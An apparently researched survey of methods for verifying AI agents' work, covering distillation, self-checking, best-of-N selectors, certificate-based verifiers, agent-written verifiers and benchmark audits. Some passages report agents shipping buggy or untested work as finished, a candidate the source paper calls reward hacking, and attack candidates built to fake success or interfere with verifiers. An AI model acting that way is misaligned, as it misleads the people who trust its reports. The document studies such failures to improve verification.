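A common way to improve a small model is *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. Usually the teacher performs the whole task, so the student learns to check and repair the teacher's candidates, which may have quite different faults from its own.

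Luo and colleagues instead propose having a teacher model take over from the student. The student works until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then continues in the same terminal with the same history, under instructions to check the work against the task, repair any defect and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the official evaluator passes the result. They then delete the special instructions and train the student to reproduce the teacher's part, using the student's part only as context.

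They compared this with ordinary distillation on the same tasks, using about 7,500 examples for each student.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Teacher's whole runs | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
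| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Training used only terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified measures how it affected other skills. Copying whole runs greatly lowered scores on this benchmark, while the handover method lowered the smallest student's score by about two points and slightly raised the scores of the other two.

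A further experiment changed only which model produced the candidate. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% on Terminal-Bench after training on continuations of its own candidates and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. The difference supports the explanation, although results varied by one to two points between repeated runs in each setting.

Better checking and repair explain only part of the improvement. On average, the gain made after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points, but the accuracy of the first candidate also rose by 5.5 points. It is unclear why, since the students' training examples began after the candidate was complete.

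### Reading the result by a different path

Another remedy leaves the generator alone and changes how the system observes its work. Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, does this for spreadsheets. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes the loop:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook through a software library that writes formulas but does not calculate them.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, recalculates every formula.
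3. A separate piece of code reads the resulting values.
4. A small model, trained for this job, compares the values with the request.
5. If the small model reports a discrepancy, Opus makes a correction and the system checks again, for at most two rounds.

The recalculation can expose a formula that looks right as text but gives the wrong value. On the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench Verified, the full system solved 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for Opus 4.6 alone. Dastidar is the company's founder and chief executive, so this is a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The company took the 80.25% figure from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, and did not rerun the test.

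Little of the 11-point difference came from the loop. With better prompts and tools, including instructions to validate its own work, Opus had already reached 89.75%. The loop rescued six more tasks, or 1.5 points. It ran on 397 tasks, with these results:

| | Result correct | Result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier reported an error | 0 | 8 |

The verifier raised no false alarms, so t, the share of correct workbooks it passed, was 1. Opus repaired six of the eight errors the verifier reported, but the verifier missed the other 32, so f, the share of incorrect workbooks it passed, was 0.8. A pass therefore raised the chance that a workbook was correct only from 89.9% to 91.8%. Most passed workbooks were correct mainly because the generator was usually right. With the same t and f on Terminal-Bench, where 32% of first candidates were correct, only about 37%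 of passed candidates would be correct.

Recalculation may still be useful despite the low detection rate, because the loop could catch only the errors that remained after Opus had validated its own work. Dastidar had not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause. Some may be formulas that correctly calculate the wrong quantity, which recalculation would not reveal.

When Opus replaced the small model as checker, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests an independent observer matters. The evidence is thin because it rests on a single run and a difference of four tasks. The small model was also a trained specialist, and nobody tried a general model from another company, which could have separated the effects of independence and training.

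### Do makers and checkers share errors?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models from one family may miss the same errors because their training is similar. Two checkers that each miss 39% of errors will together miss 15% if their misses are independent, but still 39% if they miss exactly the same errors.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much verification helped 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They calculated the gain from a verifier as its precision minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

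A further self-check may find little because the model has the same blind spots when it checks as when it solves, or because its first check has already removed the easy errors. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already rechecked their work in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively.

Cuadron and Gupta had ten newer models review their own and one another's code without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could run tests. Half of the implementations were wrong, although the agents that wrote them had submitted them as finished. Three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37 to 52% of other models' wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference between the two rates.

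The results for correct code weaken this evidence for using a different model. The OpenAI models accepted 66 to 86% of their own correct implementations and only 39 to 55% of other models', so they were more lenient towards their own code whether it was right or wrong. Using an outside reviewer lowered the acceptance rate for wrong code (f), but it lowered the rate for correct code (t) nearly as much, so a pass was weak evidence of correctness with either kind of reviewer. Even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code overall, a t/f of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the first self-checks on Terminal-Bench.

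*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this failure at 64.5% across fourteen open models, and reports that appending the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. In these cases the model could recognise the error, so a different model may not be needed to check the work.

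Changing the form of the work can also make errors less likely to match. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming problems into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of problems and 10.1% on another. With two deliberately different languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. The remaining matches may come partly from misreadings of the problem, which a second language would not correct.

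## Choosing the best of five finished runs

Many errors remain after an agent's own checks within a run. Best-of-N selection adds a separate verifier, which chooses among several finished runs of the same task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses by scoring the transcripts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* runs checks on the files and programs that each run left behind. Both have results on the same data, which consists of five runs by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kwok and colleagues released these runs with the official evaluator's grades.

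### Only mixed pools test the selector

All five runs passed on 50 of the 89 tasks, and all five failed on three. The choice of run affects the score only on the other 36 tasks, where some runs passed and some failed. A selector that always chose a failed run on those 36 would score 50 out of 89 (56%), and a perfect selector would score 86 (97%).

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives no figure for a random pick, but it can be roughly estimated from *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, NVIDIA's page about one version of the model, which lists a score of 82.7% on this benchmark. If the released runs passed at that rate, a random pick would succeed on about 74 tasks, including about 24 mixed ones.

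### Scoring the transcripts

Kwok and colleagues put two transcripts into one prompt and ask a model to rate each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary model judge keeps only the rating it prints. Their method reads the probability that the model assigns to every possible rating and takes the average:

score = Σ (probability of rating g) × g.

Suppose a judge scoring on a five-point scale gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and another a 90% chance, with the remaining probability on 4. The judge outputs 5 for both, so they tie, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

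The full method repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. It rescales the average to a number R between 0 and 1, then turns each pair of scores into a preference:

preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

A short tournament reduces the number of comparisons. Each candidate is first compared with two others, appearing once as the first transcript in the prompt and once as the second, because models tend to favour one position. The leaders are then compared with all the other candidates, and the one with the highest average preference wins. In a test with 20 runs per task, where a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time, comparing every pair raised success to 67.4%. A tournament with three leaders reached 66.2% with about a third of the comparisons.

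One task was to speed up a database query without changing its output. The correct run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The failing run stopped waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and compared its output with that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judging model, flagged the problem but described it mildly. Over 100 trials, its printed ratings on a five-point scale tied 88 times and were higher for the correct run 12 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given the correct run about 56 wins. Averaged ratings gave it 69, and a 20-point scale gave it 77, with the wrong run still rated higher in the other 23.

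With five runs per task from GPT-5.5, the method raised success on the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%.

### Checking what the run delivered

The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* builds a *certificate* for each run so that it can judge the outcome and not just the transcript. The certificate lists conditions, the checks that tested them, and the evidence those checks produced. Six model roles build it, and an ordinary program computes the verdict.

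One candidate came from a task that asks for a fast routine to find the largest eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A, with its eigenvector v. The pair must satisfy A·v = λ·v to within a standard tolerance. The system handles a candidate like this in seven steps:

1. A program replays the run's commands in the task's official environment and saves the final state.
2. An *extractor* model lists the claims in the agent's account before any check takes place.
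3. A *compiler* model writes the conditions for accepting the final result. It sees only the task description and basic facts about the starting files, so the agent's account can't narrow the goal to "the supplied tests pass".
4. A *critic* model looks for a wrong result that would meet every condition, or a correct one that would break one. The compiler then repairs the conditions, for up to four rounds.
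5. For each condition, an *oracle* model proposes a check and an *executor* model runs it. Here the executor tried 4,083 arrays and found a matrix on which the routine failed.
6. A *judger* model examines whether the check really settles the condition, and can order up to three reruns.
7. The program applies fixed rules to the evidence. In this case the verdict was "refuted".

The fault was in a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. For a matrix with top row (a, b), the routine built the eigenvector as (b, λ − a). In the failing matrix, a and b were both about −5.4 × 10²³, and the bottom row was −0.53 and 0.93. The true λ differs from a by less than 1, but standard floating-point numbers of that size are about 67 million apart, so the computer stored λ and a as the same number. This made λ − a zero, and the vector became (−1, 0). The second entries of A·v and λ·v, which should be equal, were then 0.53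 and 0. An alternative formula handled the same matrix correctly.

The official evaluator had passed this candidate. The evaluator's correctness tests use one ordinary random matrix of each size, and its speed test generates 100 more per size without checking the answers. The paper calls the candidate reward hacking. It looks more like a neglected bug, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. When the benchmark's grades are the ground truth, the verifier's correct refutation counts as a false rejection.

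The possible verdicts, from best to worst, are:

| Verdict | Evidence for the final result |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition held, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every condition held, but some of the evidence was limited |
| Partial | Nothing conclusive against a required condition, but at least one condition remains unsettled because a check could not run or an advisory condition failed |
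| Unverified | A check or its review failed to finish, or all the evidence came from the run's own record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that the result breaks a required condition |

The selector returns the run with the best verdict. The paper describes the tie-break in two ways, once as the fewest broken advisory conditions and once as the largest share of conditions verified.

### Thirty of 36 against 24

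| Selector | Verifier model | Mixed pools won (of 36) | All tasks (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (estimate) | – | about 24 | about 74 |
| Transcript scores, printed ratings | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript scores, rating probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Certificates | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Perfect choice | – | 36 | 86 |

With the same verifier model, selecting by certificate succeeded on six more tasks than selecting by transcript score. The comparison favours certificates because it counted a task as a success if any run tied for first place passed, whereas a real system has to return one run. Ties are likely with the certificates' five verdict levels and rare with averaged transcript scores.

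The scoring method also ran without its main feature, the use of the probabilities behind each rating, because GPT-5.6 Luna does not reveal them. Kwok and colleagues had measured how much accuracy is lost this way with GPT-5.5, another closed model. Its printed ratings put the correct run ahead in 74.9% of pairs, compared with 80.1% when Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied the probabilities. Nobody tried this remedy with Luna. The figure of about 28 comes from a version that did use probabilities, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash judging its own runs, and is converted from a published success rate of 88.0%.

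Luna's scores were also tightly clustered, with 139 of the 180 runs in the mixed pools scoring between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between first and second place was 0.049, and in 14 of the 36 pools the gap was below 0.02. When the gap is that small, ordinary variation between two readings of the same transcript can change the winner, as it did in the database example.

The preference formula probably explains part of the clustering. Because R runs only from 0 to 1, even a perfect run compared with a worthless one gets a preference of 0.73, and a lead of four points on the 20-point scale gets about 0.55. Stretching the scores would reduce the clustering without changing any choice. Better evidence of poor selection is that choosing by these scores won no more pools than a random pick probably would have.

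Other model judges vary just as widely. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested how well judges select from up to ten runs on 14 tasks, where a single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. With ten runs, the best judge, an agent with a refined set of judging instructions, reached 45.5%. The same kind of agent without the instructions reached 33.9%, less than it achieved with five runs. Selecting with GPT-5.2 succeeded slightly less often than a single run.

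### The six misses

The certificates chose wrongly on six mixed pools, for three reasons.

In two pools, the verifier marked a failing run "verified" because the checks relied on the agent's own work. In a database-recovery task, for example, the verifier used the database that the agent had repaired as the reference for the correct data. In two other pools, the verifier interpreted a clause too literally and refuted the only passing run. In a video task that named three software libraries, for example, it rejected a program that also imported a basic module built into Python. In the last two pools, the decisive checks could not run, as in the image-segmentation task mentioned earlier.

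A stronger verifier model avoids some of these errors. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. Luna accepted a wrong answer because it matched the agent's ranking. It also rejected a correct run because a corrupted log no longer showed a software version number. GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same instructions, made neither mistake, but it still accepted the database run and rejected the video run. In those cases the hard part was deciding what the task required, and better checks don't help if they test the wrong condition.

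### What a difference of six tasks can support

The strength of the 30-to-24 result depends on how often the two selectors disagreed, but the paper gives only the totals. In the best case for certificates, they succeeded on six tasks where the scores failed, and never failed where the scores succeeded. Two equally good selectors would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. The figure rises to about 15% for a nine-to-three split and 24% for twelve to six, the most disagreement the totals allow. The lead of about two tasks over DeepSeek's scores is too small to be evidence either way.

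Errors in the benchmark are large compared with these margins. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), these included nine tasks whose external software had changed and eight that gave some valid solutions too little time or computing power. The fixes in version 2.1 raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Version 2.1 still has gaps, as the eigenvalue task shows. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, with fixes to 19 tasks.

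The same verifier has stronger results when it advises an agent during a run. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna worked on each task with and without it:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with / only without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 11 / 3 |

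Altogether, the verifier's side won 30 disagreements and lost 9, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by about a quadrillionth, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted it by algebra, and the agent corrected it. However, the verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks it sent the agent back to work when the agent tried to stop without a certificate. Some of the gain may come from this extra work, since no comparison gave the agent the same computing time without the verifier.

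### Paying for verification only where it helps

Certificates are slow to produce even for finished runs. Generating a run took about three minutes and cost two cents, while certifying it took tens of minutes. Transcript scoring needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. But both methods require five complete runs of every task, including the 53 tasks on which the choice of run made no difference.

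Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, move the choice inside a single run. Before the agent takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, a small model scores it:

```
a = generate(next action)
if score(a) < threshold:
    A = a and some alternatives
    a = the action in A with the highest score
carry out a
```

The small model is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on 30,000 scored actions. The training data was built from 500 successful runs by stronger agents. At each step of those runs, weak and strong models proposed alternative actions. Each alternative was carried out to see its result, and GPT-5.6 scored it.

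They tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two agents. Costs are relative to one ordinary run.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of three runs, transcript scores | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Three options at every step, agent's own model chooses | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
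| Alternatives only after a low score | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

For MiniMax, the selective method generated alternatives at 3.4% of steps, or between one and two steps per task. It cost less than a third as much as choosing among three finished runs and solved slightly more tasks. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

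The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. An improvement of 1.7 points is about nine tasks out of 500, and MiniMax's results without a verifier varied by 1.4 points between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues also tuned the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 tasks. They did not retune it for DeepSeek, where the gain was nearly identical, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

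More verification could make the agent worse. On the 202-task subset, MiniMax solved 68.5% of tasks without a verifier. With a version of the small model that gave only scores, MiniMax solved 72.3% when the system generated alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because the training set contained clearly different actions, while alternatives from one agent at the same step may differ only slightly, and the small model may rank those poorly.

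The small model may therefore be more useful for deciding when to look at alternatives than for choosing among them. With the small model deciding when to look and MiniMax choosing the action, the agent solved 73.3% of the subset at 1.29 times the original cost. With the small model doing both, it solved 72.0% at 1.24 times the original cost. The difference in solve rate is well within the variation between runs.

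## Agents that write the verifier themselves

Most of the loops described so far relied on tests that people had written, but many real tasks have none. A developer can ask an agent to write the verifier before anyone attempts the task. The agent gets the instruction and the environment, and writes a program that passes or fails any candidate. This is most useful for training, where a model may practise on thousands of new tasks and each one needs an automatic reward. The certificates for finished runs include a similar step, but other models also carry out and review those checks.

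A verifier is harder to write than a solution because it must accept every valid solution, so its author has to work out what the task requires and what it leaves open. For example, one task asks for several calls to a DNA-analysis tool whose "mutation type" setting defaults to "insertion", so a call that omits the setting means the same as one that sets it to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a verifier that treated the omitted setting as blank, and the verifier rejected four of nine valid solutions. The model had tested its verifier, but every correct solution in its tests included the setting.

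### Testing generated verifiers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Of these, 95 require the right calls to software tools, 80 require the right actions in a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, and 47, from SWE-bench Verified, require a bug fix. Each verifier then judged a hidden set of candidates for its task. There were 4,993 candidates across all tasks.

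| Group | Should pass? | Candidates | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Yes | 222 | The benchmark's own solution |
| Valid variants | Yes | 1,344 | The same solution in another form, or a different route to a correct result |
| Ordinary errors | No | 2,629 | Unfinished work, missing steps, slightly wrong values, new faults |
| Attacks | No | 798 | Attempts to exploit gaps in the checks, fake success or interfere with the verifier |

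The score is

score = TPR + TNR − 100,

where TPR is the percentage of valid candidates that the verifier accepts and TNR is the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects, both averaged over tasks. If every candidate gets a verdict, this equals 100 × (t − f). A verifier that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and one that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. One that accepts a random q% of candidates scores q + (100 − q) − 100, which is also 0. A perfect verifier scores 100. One that always crashes earns no credit for either kind of candidate and scores −100.

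All 19 models ran in the same agent program, called Pi. These are some of the results:

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 6.8% | 22.8 |
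| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, accepting 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejecting 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. On average, the verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks, 40% on bug fixes and 28% in simulated environments, where no model's verifiers reached 50%.

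Scores also depended on the agent program. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own program, Opus 4.8 scored 66.2, the best of all 36 combinations of model and program. Codex, OpenAI's program, lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models that ran in it, by 4 to 27 points. The programs differed in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and these comparisons don't separate their effects.

### Verifiers that reject everything

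Many of the generated verifiers rejected every candidate. These verifiers are useless, but they raise a model's average rejection rate because they catch every error and attack. For the nine models with suitable records, they produced 88 to 96% of all false rejections. On bug fixes, GPT-5.1's verifiers accepted no attacks and no valid solutions.

Yin and colleagues also had GPT-6-astra write verifiers for all 222 tasks in four further runs. In one run, the verifiers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of them rejected everything. Leaving those out changes the averages for the other 147 tasks to

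(0.640 × 222) / 147 = 97% of valid solutions accepted, and

(0.950 × 222 − 75) / 147 = 92% of invalid solutions rejected.

So most of this model's verifiers either worked well or did not work at all, and the 64% average describes hardly any of them.

The useless verifiers never pass a candidate, so they don't make a pass less trustworthy. The ratio t/f is about 13 with or without them. If 30% of candidates are correct, a pass raises the chance that a candidate is correct to about 85%. That figure may be too high for real agents' work, since some of the wrong candidates in the test were just unfinished.

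A loop gets no result on a third of the tasks. More attempts can make up for occasional false rejections, but t is zero on 75 tasks, so no number of attempts will help there. A model training on those tasks would never earn a reward. Running one known correct solution would expose most of the faulty verifiers, but a new task usually has no such solution. A developer can still suspect a verifier that has failed many attempts by a strong model, although the task may just be hard.

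### A permitted query missing from the list

One task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, shows how a verifier can reject every valid solution. In this task, a bank's agent has to submit a card application and record the reason for a closure. GPT-6-astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a verifier with a list of allowed tools, which was meant to reject runs that made unrelated changes to the bank's records.

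The list left out a read-only query that looks up a customer's past disputes, which the task permits. All nine valid solutions included this query, so the verifier rejected them for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without replaying any.

The agent had written a test candidate that it expected to pass, but this candidate did not use the query either. The test failed for a different reason. The agent had already used all 20 of its budgeted runs in the task environment, so the verifier could not replay the candidate. The agent acknowledged that it had never seen a correct solution pass, but delivered the verifier anyway. A larger budget might have let the test pass, but the missing query would still have gone unnoticed.

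Yin and colleagues traced the failures of 16 GPT-6-astra verifiers to conditions that the tasks did not impose. Eight of the verifiers had never passed a test with a correct solution. The other eight had passed such tests, but only with solutions that the mistaken condition happened to allow. In one task, a bug fix for the web framework Django, the verifier rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The rule was meant to protect the test files, but all four valid fixes changed an ordinary source file with that name. The agent had tested the verifier with a fix that changed a different file, so the rule did not reject it. In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier that protected only the test files, and it accepted all four valid fixes and rejected all ten wrong ones.

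Asking the model to reason harder changed the overall score by about a point or less and made the agent use up its environment runs sooner. In Pi, the agent exceeded its budget on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, it did so before writing any of the verifier, which left no runs for testing it.

Opus 4.8 used its runs better on a task that involved exchanging an earbud. In Claude Code, it carried out the correct exchange, recorded the resulting state of the shop's database and had the verifier compare candidates with that state. This verifier judged all 17 candidates correctly. In Pi, Opus wrote down the exchange it expected without ever carrying it out successfully, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition back to the task's instructions and testing it with a solution that differs in a way the task permits,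 but they have not tried this.

### Auditing the benchmarks' own verifiers

The hidden candidates are only useful if their labels are right, and the benchmarks' own verifiers can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore put both through six checks:

1. *Replay*: run the benchmark's verifier on every candidate and compare its verdict with the intended label.
2. *Repeatability*: run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict stays the same.
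3. *Provenance*: link every recorded verdict to the exact candidate and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. *Label consistency*: confirm that no two candidates give the verifier identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. *Trivial baselines*: confirm that the candidates would expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
6. *Mutation testing*: alter one check in the verifier, for example by deleting it, and confirm that the verdict on at least one candidate changes.

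For the final set of tasks, the candidates detected all 1,410 alterations, which shows that they exercise the checks a verifier already has. This result can't show whether a necessary check is missing. Many wrong programs passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified because necessary checks were missing.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. Five were tool-call tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules on default settings. Three came from SWE-bench Verified, where the program that read the test output wrongly parsed the characters "<-" as a test result. The program also gave full marks to an empty report, so a change that did nothing could pass.

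The other 37 were all the tasks from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of them, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes, although a skipped test has not run and provides no evidence. The verifier for another task treated a browser that failed to start as proof that a web page was safe, and the verifier for the last task gave opposite verdicts on the same candidate.

Yin and colleagues do not say which version of Terminal-Bench they audited, but the skipped-test fault suggests it was the original format. According to the documentation for Harbor, the framework that now runs the benchmark, the original tasks shared the benchmark's own code for reading test output. This would explain how one fault affected 35 tasks. In the new format, each task produces its own reward, usually from the exit code of the testing tool pytest. Version 2.1 therefore probably doesn't have the fault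 in the same form, so the audit doesn't invalidate the self-check and best-of-five selection results, which both used that version.

The new format doesn't rule out the problem, however, because pytest also returns a success code when it skips some tests and the rest pass. This could affect version 2.1 if any of its tests can be skipped.

If the official evaluator accepts some wrong work, agents' true success rates are lower than the published ones. For example, if it accepted every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones, about 49% of the candidates that passed self-checks would be correct, not 52%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion about self-checks, but it could easily change a six-task difference between two selectors.

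Rankings of agents seem less sensitive to these defects. When Buchanan and colleagues fixed the defects they had found in version 2.0, the order of 19 agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). Since version 4.0, a change to the middle number of Terminal-Bench's version means that a verifier changed and old runs need regrading, while a change to the first number means that agents have to repeat the tasks.

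### Three additions to a coding agent

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to get better verifiers from the same model by changing the instructions and information they gave it. Three of these researchers also worked on VerifierBench. Veritas makes three additions to OpenCode, an existing coding agent.

The *evidence header* lists what the verifier can examine when it judges a candidate. If a database can settle a question, the verifier must rely on the database, not on what the agent said. In one banking task, a customer gave her date of birth, but the database held no record of an identity check. The plain OpenCode verifier accepted the conversation as proof of the check, while the Veritas verifier correctly rejected the run.

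The *rule library* holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, which the agent can search for requirements that the task leaves unstated. In an airline task, no existing basic-economy booking included a bag, so the plain version of Claude Code inferred that the free allowance was zero and rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the three additions, it found a rule that linked the allowance to membership status, and its verifier accepted the booking.

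The nine *authoring principles* include checking results rather than methods, using the loosest comparison that still separates right answers from wrong ones, and always delivering a file. One task asked for a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals, and its starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The plain OpenCode verifier accepted the placeholder because it checked only that the answer was a point on the plate. The Veritas verifier tested it on simulated damage at three known points and rejected it.

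Two of the nine principles came from a loop that tried 32 changes to Veritas. The researchers accepted both early, when any average gain on validation tasks was enough if no benchmark got worse. They later required a statistical test and a confirmation run, and none of the last seven changes met that standard.

### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with the official ones, after removing tasks and candidates on which they had found the official verifier unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

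κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the verdicts on each side are passes, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.79 means the verdicts match on about 89% of candidates. Missing verdicts counted as wrong. Every agent program used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | OpenCode alone | Best of seven plain programs | Veritas |
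|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best plain program was only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, so no single lead is convincing. The gain over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench was much larger, at 0.224, but the researchers designed the additions using those same tasks, and the airline and banking rules came from other parts of τ²-bench. The two terminal benchmarks are a fairer test because the researchers added them after finalizing the design. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, Codex did better than Veritas on the three of these four benchmarks that gave usable results.

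More information made the verifiers worse when the agent lacked the authoring principles. Without these principles, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. The agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work.

Some programs scored badly because they delivered too few working verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, Pi had the highest agreement of any program on the candidates it judged, at 0.671. But it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates, which reduced its overall figure to 0.048.

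### Too strict and too lenient

Even with the additions, the generated verifiers were much too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of environments in which no work had been done and 89% of cut or corrupted solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

The official verifiers that Zhang and colleagues audited tended to be too lenient. In 24 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. For 23 of those tasks, the official verifier checks nothing else. In another 33 tasks, it accepted at least one candidate with a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and caught only 53% of such candidates on average. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed. A checker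 in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, passed a medical-style survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

The difference probably reflects which solutions each author can test against. People who write official tests usually have a reference solution, so they notice at once if the tests reject it. An agent writing a verifier has no correct solution to try, but it can try the untouched starting state, which is wrong. If a new verifier passes that state, the software around Veritas gives the agent one chance to rewrite the verifier. No similar check catches a verifier that is too strict.

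The audit's design also made overly strict official verifiers harder to find. The researchers excluded any task whose official verifier rejected the reference solution, because they assumed their own set-up was at fault. They excluded 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks for this reason. Official tests can be too strict. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, in which developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains only tasks that passed that review.

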